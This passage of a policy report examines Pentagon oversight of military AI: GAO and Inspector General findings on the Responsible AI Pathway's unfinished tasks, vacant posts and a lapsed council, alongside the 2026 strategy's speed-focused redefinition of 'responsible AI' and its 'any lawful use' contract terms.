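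Meanwhile, the department plans to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. The command needs authorization from Congress and is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

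No new version of the directive appears to have been published since January 2023. But on 5 June 2026, the same day the House committee acted, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the department to rewrite it. Under a 2023 law, the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. This would include removing the references to the principles and the Pathway.

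## What outside reviewers found and what the 2026 strategy changed

CDAO's records listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks as unfinished in April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed it, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO published the figure in a report on 14 October 2026, after a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill called for a review of the department's Responsible AI guidance.

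The Pathway set few deadlines, so most of the 29 tasks are probably not formally late. A little over half of the plan's tasks are done, but that count ignores difficulty, so naming the Responsible AI leads counts as much as writing standard contract clauses. The count could overstate or understate progress, depending on which tasks remain.

### Ten projects in the summer of 2025

GAO surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies that work on intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. Each answered about one AI use case. These included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

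| Subject | What the ten components answered |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to. |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance. |
| Requirements | Four said that none of the requirements for their use case matched the Responsible AI tenets. |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some and four had not. |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it and three did not know. |

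GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common a problem is across the department. CDAO had counted 378 use cases but thought the true number was probably higher. The answers also come from officials describing their own projects, so they may be somewhat too favorable.

The answers on requirements are the most worrying, because testers may never check for tenets that the requirements leave out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were in early stages. That could well explain why three officials did not know about monitoring, which a team can arrange later. It is a weaker excuse for the answers on requirements, because a command is supposed to write requirements first.

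The answers on risk are harder to interpret. A "no" could mean that the tool is harmless or that nobody looked very hard. Under the Pathway, teams are supposed to look for risks, so the six that found some may be doing better than the four that found none.

Some components also described obstacles that a project team can't remove alone. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This gap is serious because many of the riskiest military uses of AI are presumably classified. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A team using such a model can answer CDAO's questionnaire honestly without knowing what data the model was trained on.

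### Seven empty posts and a council that stopped meeting

Officials told GAO that they could do more with Responsible AI if they had better access to people who understood it. CDAO had few such people because seven of the ten posts that Oliverio describes were empty. A 2023 memo had authorized the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials thought the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructured after moving under the research and engineering chief.

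Components do most of the work on individual projects, but the office has only three people to write guidance, maintain the toolkits and track 29 open tasks.

CDAO officials blamed the Working Council's lapse, from late 2024 to August 2025, on competing work, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. Both are closely related to Responsible AI, so the lapse seems to have been caused more by a shortage of staff than by a loss of interest.

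Officials from four components told GAO that during the lapse they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work from the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own governance structure and found it difficult to learn what other components did. GAO's survey took place mostly during the lapse, so its results describe components that had been without the council for at least half a year.

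GAO recommended that CDAO address the division's workforce needs and issue a charter setting out the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency. In an email, the department agreed to both recommendations. It had implemented neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published the report.

The charter would require almost no resources, and Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's warning that without one the council "is at risk of lapsing again". The department's promise to deal with its staffing shortage is harder to believe, because its own officials expect the shortage to continue. Unless something changes, the department will have to borrow people or train more of them in its components.

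### Earlier reviews

The DoD Inspector General had found similar delays in an evaluation of CDAO published in November 2024. Investigators had planned to examine how the office buys and develops AI as well as how it makes policy, but they narrowed the work to strategy and policy after finding that both needed attention.

The deputy secretary had ordered a charter for CDAO by 1 June 2022. Two years later, the charter and the instruction meant to implement it were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination involved and a shortage of staff to publish policy. More than 60 official documents still assigned responsibilities to the four organisations that had merged into CDAO, and the drafts dealt with only six of those documents. CDAO and the chief information officer also disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and therefore about where their responsibilities overlapped.

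These disputes matter because an office unsure of its own authority is badly placed to press a military service to finish a task. The Pathway's tenets have a similar weakness. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Czyz told NPR, pointing out that a memo is not a department instruction.

CDAO disputed part of the evaluation, arguing that it was already carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy through working groups. It also wanted the report to blame uneven progress on the department's "organizationally siloed structure", but the DoD Inspector General had no evidence for that explanation and declined to add it. The Inspector General closed its recommendation for an implementation plan before publication because CDAO had produced one. The recommendation on the charter and instruction was still open in November 2024. CDAO has since received its charter, which GAO cites as the basis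 for the office's authority over AI policy.

GAO's earlier recommendations have had mixed results. GAO closed one recommendation on the department's AI strategy after the 2023 version incorporated the four principles of GAO's accountability framework: data, governance, performance and monitoring. In December 2023, GAO found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that needed AI skills. According to FEDweek, the department generally agreed to assign responsibility for the problem, set a timeline and update its workforce plan.

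GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce and on collaboration were still open in May 2026, and GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out. The workforce findings matter for the Pathway's 13 workforce tasks because it is difficult to train people according to their jobs without knowing which jobs involve AI.

GAO also studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department and three other agencies, and recommended that all four update their policies to learn more from such purchases. Recurring problems included unclear requirements, weak data rights and too little early testing, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of a model's outputs with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights to do so when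 it awarded the contract. Standard contract clauses are a good way to prevent such mistakes.

### A second meaning for "Responsible AI"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave "responsible AI" a much narrower meaning in a six-page strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026. The Pathway covers the whole life of a system, but the memo's section on responsible AI deals only with two properties of the models. They must be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", which Hegseth connected with removing diversity, equity and inclusion from the department. They must also come without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The memo mentions neither the Pathway nor the five principles.

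Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. CDAO must also bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, but Hegseth set no deadline for that.

The 2026 strategy breaks only partly with earlier policy. The department's 2023 strategy also called for rapid adoption of commercial AI, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out. The 2026 memo contains no instruction for teams to stop testing for bias or keeping records.

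The biggest change is in the behaviour the department measures and rewards. CDAO must rank AI projects by speed and impact, and track "deployment velocity" for the seven leading ones. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name an AI Integration Lead, whose job is to develop AI alongside ways of fighting. The memo leaves out the Responsible AI leads that components named under the Pathway. Its metrics cover speed, usage and effect on the mission, but not how often a system fails.

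Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. AI models improve quickly, so troops with a year-old model may be at a disadvantage. However, each new version needs fresh tests. A month may be enough for a chatbot that summarizes reports, if the tests are ready in advance, but it is very little time for a model that helps choose targets.

A new "Barrier Removal Board" could make testing easier to skip. The board is supposed to meet monthly under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees CDAO, and it can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting and data sharing. The Pathway, the principles and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, so in principle the board could waive parts of each. For example, the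 team behind the vehicle-spotting software could ask the board to drop a monitoring requirement, but not a duty under the law of war. The memo does not require the board to consult anyone from the Responsible AI Division or to publish its waivers.

The board would have no authority over oversight that Congress writes into law. Both armed services committees' versions of the fiscal 2026 defense act called for AI governance frameworks and for teams to oversee and assess models, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the National Defense University.

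### What the new contracts ask of suppliers

The Pathway's task 3.1.1 and the "any lawful use" order both rely on standard contract language, but for nearly opposite purposes. Task 3.1.1 would use contracts to hold suppliers to the department's principles and make them fix products that fall short. The order's language removes limits that a supplier might put on the department. In the vehicle-spotting example, the Pathway's clause would require the company to repair a model that mistakes fallen trees for trucks, while the 2026 clause would prevent the company from forbidding the military to use the model to aim missiles.

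A contract could include both, and there is a reasonable argument for the second. Elected governments and courts arguably have a better claim to decide what the military may do than a company writing its terms of service, and a commander does not want to discover in the middle of an operation that a use is prohibited.

Usage limits sometimes contain technical information. If a company rules out a use because its model is unreliable there, deleting the limit removes the warning without fixing the model. A remediation clause may also become harder to enforce, since a supplier that sold its model for any lawful purpose can reply that it never promised good results in a particular condition, such as over snow. Program offices could avoid this by writing down the "explicit, well-defined uses" that the reliable principle already requires.

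The most prominent test has been the department's dispute with Anthropic over the company's usage limits. A federal appeals court upheld the department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

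A week later the department issued contract guidance on the other half of Hegseth's definition, ideological neutrality. The guidance carries out a 2025 executive order requiring large language models bought by the government to be truthful, politically neutral and open about uncertainty. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a form for choosing transparency requirements, standard wording for solicitations and language for the final contract. Components can adapt the wording, but compliance with the White House's rules is mandatory.

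This is close in form to what the Pathway called for with its own principles. Buyers must get enough information from a supplier to judge whether a model complies, and the guidance notes that a reseller may know less than the original developer. Some of that information could help address the Air Force's complaint about opaque models. A language model that indicates uncertainty is also easier to use safely. But the guidance covers only language models and only these qualities, so it would not help a buyer check whether an image detector works in a forest.

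### The case for speed

The Pathway told officials to consider the risks of inaction but left them to weigh those risks against the others. Hegseth made that judgment for the whole department, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech at SpaceX the same month, he complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

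The outside reviews partly support Hegseth. CDAO's charter was two years overdue, and the council that was supposed to solve shared problems stopped meeting for months. A slow office does not make AI use safer, because components that cannot get answers will probably go ahead without them.

The reviews give much weaker support to the view that caution caused the delays. Officials blamed coordination problems and staff shortages, and the project teams in GAO's survey wanted more help with Responsible AI. A general judgment that delay is the greater danger also gives little help to an official dealing with a particular system that has a known error rate.

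Defense One makes a different criticism, that under "any lawful use" AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to all military force, rather than a special one for autonomy. It adds that since the strategy does not explicitly rescind the preference for human control, commanders could interpret that preference differently or ignore it. The criticism overstates the problem for autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" whatever a contract permits. It is stronger for software outside the directive, such as a tool that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

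GAO is more diplomatic, accepting the goal of speed and repeating the Pathway's argument that responsible development is necessary "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt" AI. GAO's survey cannot show which side is right, because DOD components answered it almost five months before Hegseth signed the 2026 strategy.

### Whether the Pathway is still in force

Hegseth's memo did not withdraw the Pathway or the principles, and both seem to have remained in force at least until October 2026. CDAO was still tracking the 64 tasks in April. GAO's report treats the Pathway as current guidance and describes Responsible AI as the way the department implements its ethical principles. GAO calls the January definition a clarification, which suggests it sees the new meaning as an addition to the old one. The department also agreed to give the Working Council a charter, which it would have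 had little reason to do if it had already abandoned the plan.

The order to align existing guidance might only require CDAO to add a question about usage restrictions to its toolkit, but a broader reading could lead the office to rewrite its guidance around objectivity and unrestricted use and drop much of the material on testing and bias. Esper adopted the principles as secretary and Hicks signed the Pathway as deputy secretary, so CDAO presumably cannot cancel either on its own authority. But it controls the toolkits and much of the advice that project teams use, and could change those without formally withdrawing anything.
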